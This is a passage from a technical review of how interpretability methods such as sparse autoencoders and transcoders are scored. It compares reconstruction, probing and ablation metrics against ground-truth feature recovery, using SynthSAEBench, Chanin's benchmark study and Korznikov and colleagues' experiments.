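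Korznikov and colleagues then studied real language models, whose true features are unknown. They compared ordinary autoencoders with baselines in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. The baselines did almost as well on explained variance (0.79 against 0.85), on how well a language model could describe the learned directions (0.87 against 0.90), and on classifying text from a few directions (0.69 against 0.72). On a test of causal editing, which changes one fact about an entity while trying to leave its other facts unchanged, the baselines scored 0.73 and the ordinary autoencoders 0.72.

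One baseline let each direction move during training but kept its cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. This allows a rotation of up to 37 degrees, so the final directions are not entirely random, but it is too little to reach an arbitrary feature. With uniformly random starting points and the 73,728 directions used for Google's Gemma-2-2B, the best achievable cosine with a given feature would be about 0.67 (a calculation, not a reported figure). Such an autoencoder would recover almost no features at the 0.8 threshold, whatever its other scores.

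### Architectures that change places

*SynthSAEBench*, the source of the MCC and the uniqueness score, uses a larger and more realistic set of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others can occur only when a more general "parent" feature does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five architectures on it, each with 4,096 learned directions, of which between 15 and 45 were active at once.

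Besides the MCC, which compares directions one to one, they measure whether the learned directions are active at the right times. They treat each direction as a detector for the true feature it matches best. Its *precision* is the share of its activations that occur when the feature is present, and its *recall* is the share of the feature's appearances that it detects. The *F1 score* combines the two into one number, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

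| Architecture | Explained variance | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Poor | Best | Best, peaking at about 0.88 |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Intermediate | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Matching pursuit | Best | Poor | Poor |

Choosing an autoencoder by its reconstruction would therefore select one of the worst at finding the features. This pattern held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the hierarchy. They do not discuss how the uniqueness score ranks the architectures.

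The detectors have clear room for improvement, since even the best autoencoder does not capture all the information available in the activations. Simple supervised classifiers, trained directly on the activations to detect the 4096 most common features, reached an average F1 of 0.974.

Matching pursuit reconstructs so well because it chooses directions one at a time, while the other architectures calculate all their activations in one pass. It picks the direction that best fits the activation vector, subtracts that direction's contribution, picks the direction that best fits the remainder, and so on. Each choice can correct the error left by the previous ones, so the directions can reconstruct the vector well without being features.

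Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by packing the same features into fewer dimensions, which makes them overlap more. As the overlap increased, the other architectures explained less variance. Matching pursuit explained more variance than before, but its MCC and F1 fell. They concluded that it uses the overlap between features to improve its reconstruction.

Even random directions, with no training, can fit much of a vector if the space has few enough dimensions. Suppose matching pursuit could choose 25 times from 4096 random directions to fit a random vector. By a rough estimate, it would account for between half and three quarters of the vector's squared length in 256 dimensions, but only 13 to 21 percent in 1536 dimensions. The fit is better in 256 dimensions because the same number of directions covers the smaller space more densely.

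Even the two scores that use the ground truth can move in opposite directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made each feature's strength vary more from sample to sample, MCC rose and F1 fell for every architecture. Occasional strong activations make a feature's direction easier to learn, which raises MCC, but its weak activations become hard to distinguish from interference, which lowers F1. A component can find a feature's direction without detecting when the feature is present, or the reverse.

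### Indirect scores against true recovery

Researchers who study real models have to use indirect scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked three such scores against the ground truth by training 35 autoencoders (five architectures at seven levels of activity each) on the SynthSAEBench features.

The first score, *sparse probing*, trains a classifier to detect a feature from only a few learned directions. The other two involve ablation. *Targeted probe perturbation* removes the directions that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more accuracy that classifier loses than classifiers for related features do. *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on an irrelevant feature, removes the directions most associated with that feature, and measures how much the classifier improves.

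Chanin reports rank correlations, which are 1 if two scores put the autoencoders in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The table gives the results for features common enough that the autoencoder should have learned them:

| Indirect score | Directions used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
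| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

With 35 autoencoders, a correlation smaller than about 0.33 could easily be chance, but the disagreements between scores are still large. Spurious correlation removal tracks recovery fairly well when 10 directions are removed, but when 500 are removed, autoencoders with better recovery score worse. At the usual setting of 10, targeted probe perturbation is uncorrelated with the MCC and strongly negatively correlated with F1.

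As a simpler check, Chanin built a perfect autoencoder, with the true directions and exactly the right activations. At the usual setting, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one on spurious correlation removal, so that score depends on something besides recovery.

Sparse probing tracks the MCC more closely than F1 does. Chanin's explanation is that the probing classifier can set a separate threshold for each direction, so a direction that is active too often does not lower the probing score, whereas it lowers F1 by reducing precision. However, sparse probing scores saturate. With 16 directions, almost every trained autoencoder detected single features with more than 99 percent accuracy, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

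The ablation scores should not be written off entirely, because they can detect a fault that probing misses. Chanin took an autoencoder trained on a real language model and shuffled its output directions, so that each learned unit still responded to the same inputs but wrote some other unit's direction:

| Score | Original | Output directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 |
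| Quality of verbal descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| Causal editing, leaving other facts intact | 0.697 | 0.290 |

The shuffle does not affect the probing and verbal description scores, because they depend only on when a unit is active. The three scores based on intervening on the autoencoder all fall sharply, so they can detect a broken autoencoder, even though two of them rank working ones poorly.

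The MCC's formula implies that it would miss this fault too, because it compares the set of learned directions with the set of true ones in any order, and shuffling leaves the set unchanged. MMCS has the same weakness when it compares only an autoencoder's output directions. For a parameter decomposition, a whole-matrix cosine would catch the equivalent fault, because a rank-one matrix includes both the direction a component reads and the direction it writes.

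Similar mismatches can arise without deliberate shuffling. In a small, unreviewed test posted online in 2026, one researcher trained autoencoders on the activations of a toy superposition model. Across well-represented features, the cosine similarity between a feature and its best match had a correlation of 0.657 with the causal effect of ablating or amplifying that match, so it accounted for less than half of the variation in the effect.

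In a deliberately weak configuration, 22 features had a matching unit by cosine similarity, but for 17 of them that unit was never active when the feature appeared alone. One of the 17 had a cosine of 0.92. In the best configuration, this happened for 2 of 22 features. The test is too small to give a reliable failure rate, and it covers single features, not whole decompositions. Still, it shows that training can produce a unit that has the right output direction but does not respond to its feature.

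Chanin also checked whether the scores agree with each other on a real language model. The average rank correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44 for four autoencoders that differed a lot and 0.08 for four variants of one architecture. These figures are rough because, with only four items to rank, swapping two neighbours changes a correlation by 0.2. Still, it makes sense that scores would agree more on large differences in quality than on small ones.

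That may be true of parameter decompositions as well. MMCS, ML2R and the component counts all favour SPD over APD on the superposition models, but the difference there is large, and scores agree most easily on large differences. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they would also agree on two SPD runs with slightly different penalties.

### A language model with known neurons

Reconstruction and recovery agree closely in one set of experiments on the small language model from *Sparse Transformer*, whose neurons Korznikov and colleagues treat as the ground truth. The transcoder described earlier (error 0.01, MMCS 0.709) did better on both scores than a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer's output (error 0.038, MMCS 0.465).

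The neurons are closer to planted mechanisms than the synthetic features are, because each neuron reads from the network, computes something and writes a result. The transcoder has to reproduce that computation, while the autoencoder only has to reconstruct its output. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this extra constraint rules out some solutions that reconstruct well but use the wrong directions.

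They repeated the comparison with different limits on activity and with two other architectures:

| Setting | Transcoder error | Transcoder MMCS | Autoencoder error | Autoencoder MMCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 16 active | 0.0068 | 0.720 | 0.0247 | 0.469 |
| TopK, 8 active | 0.0094 | 0.709 | 0.0358 | 0.464 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.0099 | 0.701 | 0.0451 | 0.411 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.0237 | 0.661 | 0.0681 | 0.378 |
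| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.0361 | 0.559 | 0.0528 | 0.365 |

The transcoder does better on both scores in every row. The transcoders rank in the same order on both scores, and so do the autoencoders, except that the last two rows swap places. Over all ten results, the rank correlation between low error and high MMCS is 0.95 (calculated from the table, not reported in the paper).

The Matryoshka transcoder and the autoencoder with 8 active directions are an exception. They have nearly the same error, 0.0361 and 0.0358, but their MMCS values are 0.559 and 0.464. Judged by reconstruction alone, they would seem to have recovered the neurons equally well.

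The scores agree much better here than in the *Sanity Checks* experiment, and the reason is unclear. Both have 32 times as many true directions as dimensions, so crowding is similar. But the synthetic data had 20 features active in 100 dimensions, while this layer has 8 neurons active in 256. One possible explanation, which nobody seems to have tested, is that fewer wrong combinations reconstruct the output well when so few directions are active at once.

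Matryoshka also has the worst recovery in this table, although it had the best in SynthSAEBench. One plausible reason is that its nested dictionaries suit SynthSAEBench's hierarchy of general and specific features, whereas the neurons here have no hierarchy. It may also matter that SynthSAEBench has far more features than learned directions, while here there are as many learned directions as neurons. An architecture's ranking on one kind of answer key may therefore not hold on another.

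The scores can agree on the ranking even if the recovery is poor. A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and on the neurons' input side the transcoder's MMCS was lower, at 0.564. The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. An MMCS of 0.709 could mean that about 62 percent of the neurons had perfect matches and the rest were at the chance level of 0.23, which would be a partial success, or that every match was 45 degrees off, in which case the transcoder had not really found any neuron.

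The same model provides a comparison of two ablation scores on parts that are certainly right, because they are the neurons themselves. For 16 short prompts, Korznikov and colleagues searched for small groups of neurons that explain the model's next word. Both scores measure how much of the word's original probability remains, the first when only the group is kept and the second when the group is removed. A good group should score near 1 on the first and near 0 on the second.

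For 15 of the 16 prompts, a group of at most 50 neurons preserved at least 95 percent of the probability, and the median size was 12. For the prompt ending in "mirror", three neurons were sufficient to preserve 96 percent, but they weren't necessary, since removing them still left 90 percent. For the prompt ending in "paper", removing 18 neurons cut the probability to a fifth or less, but no group of up to 50 neurons could preserve 95 percent of it.

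Korznikov and colleagues take the first pattern as a sign that the model has several routes to the same word. The two copying layers caused the same difficulty in the redundancy test. This pair of scores cannot distinguish a wrong component from one that has a substitute.
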